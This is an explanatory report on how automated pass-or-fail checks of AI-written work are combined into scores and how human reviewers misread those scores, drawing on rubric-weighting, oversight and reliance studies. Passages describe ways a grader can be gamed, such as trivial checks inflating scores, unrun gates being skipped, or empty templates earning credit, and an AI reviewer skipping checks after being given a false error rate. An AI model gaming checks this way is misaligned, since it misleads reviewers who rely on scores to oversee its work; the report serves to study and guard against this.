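| Bayes' rule, assuming independent checks | 91% | 42% |

A gate carries no weight, so the score in the fourth row covers only the other nine checks. Draft A passes eight of them and scores 89. Only the last row, which gives the probability that each draft is sound, depends on the base rate and the checks' error rates.

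A cap leaves lower scores unchanged and reduces all higher scores to the same number. In this example, a draft that passes both strong checks and fails four weak ones also gets 60. A reviewer can't tell from the 60 alone whether the figures are wrong or the formatting is poor, so the display has to show which.

Gates cause problems when a check fails sound work. The figures check fails 5% of sound drafts, so a figures gate on 10,000 drafts would stop 350 of the 7,000 sound ones, along with 1,800 of the 3,000 faulty ones. About one in six stopped drafts would be sound. Gates work best for checks that almost never fail sound work, or whose false alarms a person can clear quickly.

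In the ExpertCrowd-SWE results, which cover 3,495 attempts by seven AI models, blockers lowered the scores of 7.8% of attempts and gates reduced another 2.3% to zero. Without these rules, the models' average scores would have been 1.1 to 3.7 points higher, and their ranking would have been the same. The effect on a single attempt is what matters to a reviewer with one piece of work to judge, and it was much larger. A failed blocker lowered the score by 21 to 27 points on average, depending on the model.

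The gates mattered most for strong models. Without them, attempts that failed a gate would have scored an average of 43 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and close to zero for three of the weaker models.

### Importance and evidence

A designer might give the figures check a high weight for importance, because a wrong figure does serious harm, or a high weight for evidence, because its result is strong evidence of whether the draft is sound. Both reasons apply to the figures check, but for many checks only one does.

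Suppose the tool gains an eleventh check, in which a language model looks for missing legal risks. Leaving out a major lawsuit is a serious fault, so the designer gives this check a weight of 5 and each of the other ten a weight of 1. But the model is bad at the task and passes 95% of sound drafts and 90% of faulty ones. A draft that passes this check gets a third of the maximum score from it, but the pass multiplies the odds that the draft is sound by only 1.06.

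If a score's weights reflect both how likely a fault is and how much harm it could do, reviewers can't read the score as a measure of either. A score of 80 could mean that the draft probably has a minor fault, or that it might have a disastrous one.

Designers can avoid this by estimating the probability of each error first and then weighting it by importance. Suppose that, after the checks, there is a 2% chance that the net profit is wrong and a 30% chance that a date has the wrong format. If a wrong date does 1 unit of harm and a wrong profit does 1,000, the expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units for the profit and 0.30 × 1 = 0.3 units for the date. The reviewer should look at the profit first, even though it is much less likely to be wrong.

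The OECD handbook describes how some designers weight indicators by expert opinion, while others give more weight to those with reliable data. The drawback of weighting by reliability is that it favors whatever is easy to measure.

The handbook suggests setting importance weights by giving experts a fixed number of points to divide among the indicators. This works best with no more than 10 to 12 indicators, so the brief's ten checks are just within range. However, experts may give points to what seems urgent at the time rather than what matters most.

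### Evidence weights from likelihood ratios

Weights for evidence follow from Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms turns its multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition:

log odds after the checks = log odds before + sum of the log likelihood ratios

If t is a check's true-accept rate and f its false-accept rate, a pass adds ln(t ÷ f) and a failure adds ln((1 − t) ÷ (1 − f)), which is normally negative. For the brief's checks, the values are:

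| Check | Added by a pass | Added by a failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.865 | −2.485 | 3.350 |
| Weak | 0.054 | −0.693 | 0.747 |

The starting value is ln(70 ÷ 30), or 0.847. The totals for the two drafts are:

- Draft A: 0.847 + (2 × 0.865) + (7 × 0.054) − 0.693 = 2.26
- Draft B: 0.847 + 0.865 + (8 × 0.054) − 2.485 = −0.34

Converting these log odds back into probabilities gives the 91% and 42% in the earlier table.

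The last column gives each check's evidence weight, which is how much higher the total is if the check passes than if it fails. A strong check should therefore count about 4.5 times as much as a weak one. Passes can still offset failures, but only as much as the evidence justifies. Passing all eight weak checks adds only 0.43, about a sixth of what failing the figures check subtracts.

With these weights, the ordinary formula still measures the share of possible points earned and leaves out the base rate, so its score is not a probability. It gives Draft A 94, close to its 91% probability of being sound, but it gives Draft B 74 when its probability is 42%. To get a probability, the tool has to add each check's contribution to the starting log odds and then convert the total.

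The method also needs measured error rates, which small samples can distort. If none of 20 sound drafts failed a check, the estimated likelihood ratio for a failure would be zero, and a single failure would make a draft appear certainly faulty. Statisticians usually prevent this by adding a small number to each count. Correlated checks also cause errors, because adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios counts some evidence twice.

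*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weights like these work better than equal votes. For each of 26 design tasks, such as arranging a music practice room or a book cover, an AI model wrote 50 short checking programs. Each program could pass a layout, fail it or abstain. A method called Weaver estimated how often each program passed good layouts and failed bad ones, and used those estimates to weight the program's vote. Weaver based the estimates on about ten layouts labeled by a person and on the programs' patterns of agreement on unlabeled layouts.

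The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a rule accepts bad layouts or rejects good ones. Weaver averaged 0.84 for rooms, compared with 0.79 for an equal vote. The gap was wider for posters (0.79 against 0.62) because many of the programs rejected good posters, and an equal vote gave those programs as much weight as the rest. Some of the gain may have come from a filter that removed unreliable programs before Weaver weighted the others.

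Weights learned from the ten labeled layouts alone were less dependable, doing slightly worse than equal votes for rooms (0.77) and somewhat better for posters (0.69). A team with only a few labeled examples may therefore do no better with fitted weights than with equal ones.

### Missing results

Sometimes a check returns no result. It may not apply, as when a brief has no charts for the chart-label check to examine. It may have crashed, or someone may have skipped it to save time. The tool then has to decide what to do with the check's weight. Suppose a draft passes seven checks, fails one and has no result for the other two:

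| Treatment of the two missing results | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 9 ÷ 10 | 90 |
| Leave them out | 7 ÷ 8 | 88 |
| Give half credit | 8 ÷ 10 | 80 |
| Count them as failures | 7 ÷ 10 | 70 |

Software often has a default for handling criteria that could not be assessed. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework in which AI judges score text against written criteria. A judge can answer that it cannot assess a criterion, for example because an attachment is missing. By default, the framework then leaves that criterion out of both the points earned and the points available. Users can instead have it counted as zero, partial credit or a failure. If no criteria are left, the score is 0, which a reader could mistake for a complete failure.

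Leaving out missing results is risky when the missing check is important. Suppose the figures check times out and the draft passes the other nine checks. The score is 9 ÷ 9, or 100, although nothing has checked the figures. If timeouts are equally common for sound and faulty drafts, this draft has about a 90% chance of being sound. Draft A scores only 90 but is slightly more likely to be sound, at 91%, because it passed the figures check.

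A missing result can be evidence. For example, the figures check might crash because the brief cites a filing that does not exist. If the check crashed on 2% of sound drafts and 10% of faulty ones, a crash would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2. The probability that the draft is sound would then fall to about 63%, but the score would still be 100.

How to score a missing result therefore depends on why it is missing. If a check does not apply, it makes sense to leave it out, though drafts with different sets of applicable checks are then harder to compare. If a check crashed, the tool should run it again, and give no credit if there is still no result. A gate or blocker with no result should count as not passed, whether it crashed or someone skipped it, because otherwise the easiest way to get past a critical check would be not to run it.

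The same issue affects averages over many attempts. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran attempts that reached a limit on steps or output. This removed 55 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which averaged 40.0% on the 495 that counted. Counting those 55 as zeros would have lowered its average to about 36%.

### Credit for nothing

Counting a check that does not apply as a pass is worse than leaving it out. *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) gives an example in which five AI checkers examined a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. One looked only for unit conversion mistakes. The problem had no units, so this checker found no mistakes and approved the answer, and its approval counted as much as any other vote.

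An almost empty brief could get a high score in the same way. A file that contains only the required headings has no figures that fail to match the filings, no unsupported claims, no broken links and no misspelled words. If the tool counts a check as passed whenever it finds nothing wrong, the file fails only the length check and scores 90.

Easy checks inflate the scores of real drafts too. Suppose the designer adds ten checks that every draft passes, such as whether the file contains text. Draft B now passes 19 of 20 checks, and its score rises from 90 to 95. The new checks have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that Draft B is sound is still 42%. With enough such checks, any draft's score would approach 100. A designer may do this without intending to mislead, since easy checks take the least effort to write. Gates and caps are unaffected, because adding checks doesn't remove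 a failure.

Vrdoljak and colleagues test each grader before using it, to make sure it gives no credit for work that wasn't done. The unchanged code and a version with only a new comment added must both score 0 and fail every criterion. The engineer's own solution must score 100%. A designer could test the brief's checks the same way by running them on an empty template, then remove or rewrite any check that the template passes.

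Overlapping checks cause a related distortion. If two checks measure the same thing, the score counts it twice. Statisticians often look for such overlap by measuring correlation, but the OECD warns against relying on correlation alone. In one index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they may measure different aspects of adoption. For AI-generated work, the designer has to ask whether two checks can catch different faults.

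### Tests of weighting methods

Research on weighting mostly concerns rubrics, the lists of criteria that an AI judge uses to score an answer. Experiments typically test a method by having it choose the better of two answers and measuring how often its choice matches a human preference or another reference label.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how weighting criteria equally can favor the worse answer. In one example, an answer that named the wrong capital of France beat a correct one because it had a heading and a friendly closing. In another, an answer beat a more informative one after getting credit for the same recommendation under three overlapping criteria.

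Their remedy is to have a language model compare the criteria in pairs. The model judges which criterion matters more, once in each order, and the pair counts as a tie if the two judgments disagree. The method combines the comparisons into one set of weights, and prompts the model to reconsider if too many contradict each other. Ten criteria require 90 comparisons per round, but a tool with fixed checks would need to set its weights only once.

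These weights chose the better answer more often than equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking a model to assign all the weights at once was less reliable and did slightly worse than equal weights on two of the benchmarks. The gains from pairwise comparison may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark.

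In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give more weight to criteria on which the judge is more certain. They ask the judge about each criterion in six wordings, and if the answers disagree, the criterion gets a lower weight. They set the weight with conformal calibration, a statistical technique that compares the level of disagreement with about 2,000 earlier judgments whose correct answers are known.

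This method beat equal weights in all 15 combinations of three judges and five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 13.4 points. Part of the gain came from taking a majority vote over the six wordings. In the combination with the largest gain, the vote alone accounted for 5.7 of the 13.4 points.

An AI judge's certainty about a check doesn't measure how important the check is or how much evidence it provides. A judge can be certain, and correct, that a brief's dates have the right format, but that reveals little about whether the brief is sound. Pan and colleagues note that format checks tend to be the clearest. Their method could therefore give the highest weights to some of the least informative checks on the financial brief.

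Other results suggest that choosing good criteria matters more than combining them well. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and the judgments fixed and changed only the combining rule. They tried discounting overlapping criteria, combining scores through a hierarchy, and doing both. Compared with a simple weighted sum, these rules changed accuracy by between −1.67 and +0.27 points.

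That simple weighted sum already used importance ratings from 1 to 5, so the result does not show that equal weights are just as good. Yang and colleagues found that a similar discount for overlap raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 points over equal weights. Plausibly, moving away from equal weights brings most of the benefit, and further refinement adds little. Qian and colleagues also did not test gates or caps.

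Experiments by Pan and colleagues illustrate how much the criteria can matter. With one judge and one benchmark, replacing human-audited criteria with AI-written ones reduced accuracy under equal weights from 79.1% to 53.8%, barely better than guessing. The paper's weighting method raised accuracy with the AI-written criteria only to 55.1%. For the financial brief, adding a check that can detect a missing lawsuit would probably help more than adjusting the weights of the existing ten checks.

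These experiments are less informative about the scores that reviewers see. A method that compares two answers to the same question only has to rank them correctly, so it still picks the right one if it scores both 20 points too high. A reviewer usually has a single draft, and a score 20 points too high could lead them to accept a faulty one. Average accuracy can also hide the rare cases in which high scores on some criteria mask a serious fault in another.

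### The case for a plain sum

Anyone can recalculate an equally weighted sum from the list of results, and its designer does not have to defend a weight of 5 rather than 4. The OECD describes weights as value judgments whatever method produces them. It says there may be no objective way to choose them, which it considers acceptable as long as the process is transparent.

Equal weights can also work well. Lifshitz and colleagues generated 16 answers to each question and chose the one with the most approvals from a group of AI checkers. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, this gave 66% accuracy on competition mathematics, compared with 59% for choosing the most common answer. But the researchers had first selected the checkers that worked best for each subject, in effect giving the rest a weight of zero.

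Another advantage is partial credit, which weighted sums also give. In the ExpertCrowd-SWE results, four of the seven models met every criterion in only 1% to 4% of attempts, so a pass-or-fail grade would barely distinguish them. With partial credit, their averages ranged from 32% to 40%, and one was clearly ahead. A developer can also use a partial-credit score to see whether a draft is improving.

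Partial credit is less useful for deciding whether to accept the work. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3%, but earned full credit on only 26.6% of its attempts. Most attempts completed much of the task but lacked something the engineer had asked for.

The objection to a plain sum is therefore strongest when a single failure, such as wrong figures in a brief, makes the work unacceptable. A designer can make the figures check a blocker or a gate and add up the other checks equally. This keeps formatting passes from hiding wrong figures, without requiring a weight for every check. People may still disagree about which checks should be blockers or gates, but they will have less to argue about than if they had to set ten separate weights.

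## How reviewers read a high score

### Two inferences from one number

Suppose a reviewer sees "90%" above Draft B of the financial brief, skims the text and approves it. The reviewer has inferred that a draft passing nine of ten checks is probably correct, and that a probably correct draft needs little checking.

Either inference can go wrong without the other. Draft B has only a 42% chance of being sound, so a reviewer would be wrong to call it "probably correct". Draft A has a 91% chance, so a reviewer would be right to call it that, but the 9% risk can still justify a careful read if a wrong figure would reach investors.

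*(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) classifies similar mistakes in software testing. Testers may accept coverage figures or summaries as sufficient evidence without asking whether they are relevant, or trust the summary of a test run instead of looking at specific failures and skipped tests. The classification does not include how often testers make these mistakes.

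No published experiment appears to have shown people an aggregate of pass-or-fail checks and measured either inference. The evidence comes from studies of related displays, such as suggested marks, AI judges' ratings and confidence percentages.

Software projects keep records of how reviewers respond to pass-or-fail checks, but the records are hard to interpret. Many projects run an automated build that compiles and tests each proposed change. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), the result generally influences whether reviewers accept the change, though they sometimes accept one whose build failed. It also reports that more reviewers take part when builds pass, and *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) also links build results to participation. This seems to contradict the idea that a pass discourages checking, although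 reviewers may just be waiting for the build to pass before they start. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023) cites a study in which developers discussed changes less after their projects introduced automated builds. They may have been checking less, or the builds may have left them fewer mistakes to discuss.

### Judging whether work is correct

The experiment most similar to showing reviewers an aggregate score tested whether people correct a wrong summary when they can see the individual results. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers, for a fair mark of 8, or one, for a fair mark of 2. The researchers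 randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or an AI system, and each teacher then chose a mark.

Anyone who counted the correct answers could work out the fair mark, but many teachers missed it by a wide margin:

| Fair mark | Suggested mark | Average error, suggestion from "colleague" | Average error, suggestion from "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 5 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

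When the suggestion was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI made errors about 22% larger, after adjustment for differences such as subject and county. The AI label made no statistically significant difference when the suggestion was too high, which is the case more relevant to a flattering score. In that case, teachers were off by nearly two points whichever source they saw.

The experiment differs importantly from the brief because its 5 was a wrong summary of the list, while Draft B's 90 is a correct count that reviewers can misread. The stakes were also low, since each teacher marked one exercise in an online survey.

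*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts notice when an AI judge is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. They then saw an AI judge's ratings and reasons, said how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's ratings by at least two points. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

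The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors in the AI's ratings. They caught 51% of the ratings that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% of two-point errors to 55% of four-point errors. The experts also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct ratings.

The experts let 90% of correct ratings and 56% of wrong ones stand, so an expert's failure to object has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. As a rough comparison, a pass on one of the brief's strong checks has a ratio of 2.4. The 56% includes neutral answers, so the experts did not actively endorse all of those wrong ratings.

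After seeing a planted error, experts revised their own rating only 21% of the time, and about one in six of those revisions moved toward the wrong rating. So they adopted few of the errors, even though they failed to object to many. A reviewer who receives a finished draft with a score has usually not formed an opinion beforehand, and so may be easier to mislead.

The study was small, and one researcher settled the correct ratings after reading the AI's comments. The researchers also kept only planted errors that an expert could verify from the video alone. Errors that require outside knowledge, like the brief's missing lawsuit, are probably harder to catch.

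Reading the work closely may not make up for a misleading score, because well-written text can mislead reviewers too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers with explanations, but no score, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

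Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right answer as more likely to be correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling the difference. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, so the size of the overestimate may not apply to specialists reviewing current models.

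The checks themselves are also hard to inspect. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers whether AI-written assertions correctly described what a function does. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

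Such mistakes can be subtle. In one of the researchers' examples, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it would fail a correct program that counts two identical numbers as close. Explanatory comments did not help programmers overall, and poor comments made them more confident than no comments. A reviewer who opens the list behind a score may therefore accept a badly designed check as readily as a good one.

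### Anchoring and easier questions

Anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it, may be one reason people accept a score. Goulas and colleagues interpret their results this way. But they had no group of teachers who marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the error the suggested 5 caused. Teachers who dislike giving very high or very low marks would make similar errors even without the suggestion. The experts in the study by Dong and colleagues rated the videos before seeing the AI's numbers and seldom changed their ratings toward the wrong ones. So if anchoring matters for scores, it is probably strongest when reviewers see the score before the work.

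Another explanation is attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they face. Checking whether a brief is sound takes an hour with the filings, so a reviewer may instead judge whether its score is high, which takes a second. Attribute substitution would also explain why longer explanations made participants more confident in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, since length is easier to judge than correctness.

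*Verified, not generated* (2026) describes something similar among university students who used AI study materials with a "verified" label. Their accounts suggest that they used the label as an easy substitute for checking the materials themselves. They had some reason to trust it, because it referred to a tutor they knew. According to the study, however, a label can stay in place after the checking behind it has become cursory, for example because the amount of material has outgrown the time available. A score can hide the same change, since "90%" looks the same whether the ten checks are demanding or trivial. The support for attribute substitution is still indirect, because none of this work tested it with scores.

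### Learning what a score means

People might learn to correct for a misleading score as they use it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds each. In each round, a participant watched colored dots for one second, saw an AI's answer about which color had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Participants found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time. Each color actually had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

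Each participant saw one of four relationships between confidence and accuracy:

| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

When the AI was overconfident, participants at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. A statistical model of their judgments suggests that people began too trusting, treating a stated confidence of 50% as about a 65% chance of being right. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

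These results are encouraging for tools whose scores are consistently too high, but reviewers of the brief rarely find out at once whether they were right to approve a draft. A missing lawsuit might come to light months later or never. Li and Steyvers did not test delayed or absent feedback, but they acknowledge that it would probably make learning harder.

The AI's confidence was also unusually informative, since someone who understood it perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. By contrast, Draft A and Draft B both score 90, so a reviewer could not learn to tell them apart by the score alone, however much feedback they received.

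### From "probably correct" to less checking

The experiments described so far measure how well people judge correctness. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) also measured how much people checked the AI's answers. The 192 participants were given eight difficult medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on uncertain words. Everyone could search the web or open links to check an answer.

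Scores for each step reduced outside checking, but the researchers report no such effect for the overall score. The overall score made people less confident in their own answers but did not make them agree with the AI more often. Highlighting individual words did increase agreement. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a single number makes people check less. But it showed the overall score as a red bar that grew longer as the AI's uncertainty increased, and people may respond differently to a prominent "90%".

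In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63 users of an AI tool for writing literature reviews. The tool requires a person's approval at several stages. After using it briefly, 22 of the users (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

People's stated trust in a model may not match how much they rely on it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 participants reported trusting a language model less when an interface broke its answers into claims and showed the evidence for each. Their reliance on the model did not change significantly, though a study of this size could miss a modest change.

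The best-supported reason people check less is to save effort. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research showing that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. It also cites an experiment in which people had to work on a task before seeing the AI's answer, which reduced over-reliance but required more effort.

Rare errors could also discourage checking. Among drafts of the brief that pass all ten checks, only about one in 21 is faulty, so a reviewer who reads each one carefully will usually find nothing. It seems plausible that such a reviewer would gradually pay less attention, but the experiments here provide little evidence either way because their error rates were much higher. Half of the AI's answers were wrong in the experiments by Villavicencio and colleagues and Li and Steyvers, and every suggested mark was wrong in the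 one by Goulas and colleagues. If rarity does make people careless, these experiments understate the share of errors that reviewers miss in practice.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Checking less is not always a mistake, because a reviewer's time has a cost too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model of how long a reviewer should spend. It treats checking as a search for a fault that may not be there, and uses four quantities:

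- q, the probability that the draft is faulty
- κ, the average time it takes to find a fault that is there, in minutes
- R, the time it takes to repair a fault the reviewer finds
- c, the time a missed fault costs later

If there is a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The first few minutes of checking are the most productive, and each later minute is less likely to find anything. Another minute is worthwhile as long as it is expected to save more than a minute of later trouble. This stops being true once the probability that the draft still contains an undiscovered fault falls to a certain threshold:

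threshold = κ ÷ (c − R)

best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ threshold)

If q is already below the threshold, checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, it takes 5 minutes on average to find a fault, 10 minutes to repair one, and 600 minutes to deal with one that gets through. The threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

A more accurate AI therefore shortens checking at first, without reducing the number of missed faults. A reviewer who knows the true risk always stops checking when the remaining risk reaches the same threshold. Missed faults decrease only when the AI's error rate drops below that threshold.

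Now suppose a reviewer underestimates the risk by a factor of m. The reviewer spends κ × ln m fewer minutes checking and lets through m times as many faults. The net loss, after counting the time saved, is:

loss = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

The formula applies as long as the reviewer still does some checking, which requires the risk they perceive to be above the threshold.

Someone who reads Draft B's 90% as the probability that it is sound will assume a 10% risk, when the real risk is 58%. That makes m equal to 5.8. With the values from Lijo's example, the expected costs in minutes are:

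| Per draft | Reviewer assumes a 58% risk | Reviewer assumes a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Repairing faults found | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Dealing with missed faults later | 5.1 | 29.5 |
| Total | 31.9 | 47.1 |

The over-trusting reviewer finishes about 9 minutes sooner, but the draft takes about 15 minutes more overall. The chance that a fault gets through rises from 0.85% to 4.9%. A manager who measures only reviewing time will think this reviewer is more efficient.

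The average loss across all drafts that score 90 is smaller, since many resemble Draft A. Drafts that score 90 have an average risk of about 27%, and a reviewer who assumes 10% loses about 3.5 minutes per draft. Excessive caution also wastes less time than over-trust. A reviewer who assumes a 58% risk when the true risk is 10% loses about 4.7 minutes in unnecessary checking.

The model assumes that a draft has at most one important fault and that the reviewer does not know where to look. A reviewer who knew that Draft B had failed the figures check would go straight to the figures and probably find the fault much faster. If searches follow a different pattern, the formula for the loss no longer holds exactly. Lijo proves that even then, underestimating the risk never leads a reviewer to check more or to miss fewer faults.

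The model describes an ideal reviewer, but real people seem to make similar tradeoffs. Lijo cites a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which participants weighed the effort of checking against what was at stake.

### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust using AI models as reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written briefs that gave three figures for each of three companies, and it could look up any of the nine figures in the companies' filings. The prompt set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each missed error.

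In the main comparison, the true error rate was 30%. When the prompt gave this rate, the reviewer checked essentially every figure and no errors got through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the prompt, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost about 135 minutes later.

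The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, and all the errors it missed were in figures it had not looked up. Lijo also added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but 17.5% of briefs still went out with an error. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

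The AI reviewer was largely following its instructions. Under the trade-off they set, checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes and is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 4.5%. At a stated rate of 3%, checking nothing was therefore better than checking everything. The experiment shows how much harm a false reliability figure can do when a reviewer acts on it consistently. Human reviewers are rarely given such an explicit trade-off, so their checking may depend less on the stated rate.

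### Reviewers who trust too little

Surveys suggest that many reviewers initially distrust AI-generated work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about code changes written by people and by AI. About 65% reported lower initial trust in the AI-written changes, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

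When some uncertainty remained, 44% of respondents said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. They were also less likely to consider test coverage sufficient evidence for AI-written code, and more likely to want to reason through the critical cases themselves.

However, these are reviewers' own accounts, and evidence about their behavior is more mixed. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labeling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The rise in approvals without comment at the company He and colleagues studied suggests that reviewers may also set aside their general distrust when they are busy.

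Reviewers who distrust a correct AI assessment can miss errors that it caught. In the study by Dong and colleagues, all 12 experts initially accepted a biology video's wrong explanation of when cells copy their DNA, while the AI judge flagged the error. Across the ratings that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessments. The study had no comparison group that rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

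People may resist an AI more when it is more confident. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Participants saw predictions from a fictitious AI lie detector that was right either 89% or 54% of the time. They followed the more accurate version more closely. But the more confident a prediction was, the further they moved away from it, especially when the prediction was that the writer was lying. Their changes to the predictions either made the results worse or didn't improve them.

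The rating scale may explain part of this pattern, because people who avoid extreme answers will be further from an extreme prediction than from a mild one. That would not explain why participants resisted accusations more. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their ability to spot lies, assume honesty because lies are fairly rare, and dislike accusing others. A score of 90% is closer to an all-clear than to an accusation, so these results may be more relevant to how reviewers treat low scores.

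Experts can also give an AI too little weight in their own field. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as statistically independent of their own information. This mistake can make them overconfident when the AI agrees with them, because the same misleading feature of a scan may have fooled both. Reviewers of the brief could make the same mistake if they find a draft convincing and then take a score of 90% as independent confirmation.

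## Displaying the score

A tool that has run ten checks on a draft can show the reviewer a single number, the ten results, the reasons for them, the source passages behind them, or a combination. Researchers have tested several of these displays, but they mostly used one AI's verdict and its confidence rather than a count of checks passed.

### Evidence, verdicts and confidence

The most detailed comparison is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to users was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct labels.

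The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict on the sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted results. The AI's answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 30 of 40 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 75%. The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

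Ten groups of crowd workers, averaging 72 people each, then judged sentences on which the AI had been less confident. One group worked without the AI. Eight saw different selections from its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and one saw a case for each side. The main results cover the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, on which the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. Three of the ten groups show the pattern:

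| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate that follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.

Search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A reader can use a genuine quotation even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but they also led people to repeat its mistakes. A verdict with a confidence figure but no reasoning had a similar effect. When the AI was wrong, people who saw this were significantly less accurate than the unaided group.

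This over-reliance occurred even though the instructions said that the AI could make mistakes and the screen described each verdict as a prediction that could be incorrect. A bonus for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance on the reasoning and verdicts either. It is less clear that the confidence figure itself did harm, because a verdict shown alone also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, though not by a statistically significant amount.

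The quotations stopped helping as people gained experience. In a later wave, with about 470 people per group, unaided accuracy on the same 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotations made no significant difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Professionals who review financial briefs every week may be more like these practiced raters than like the earlier groups.

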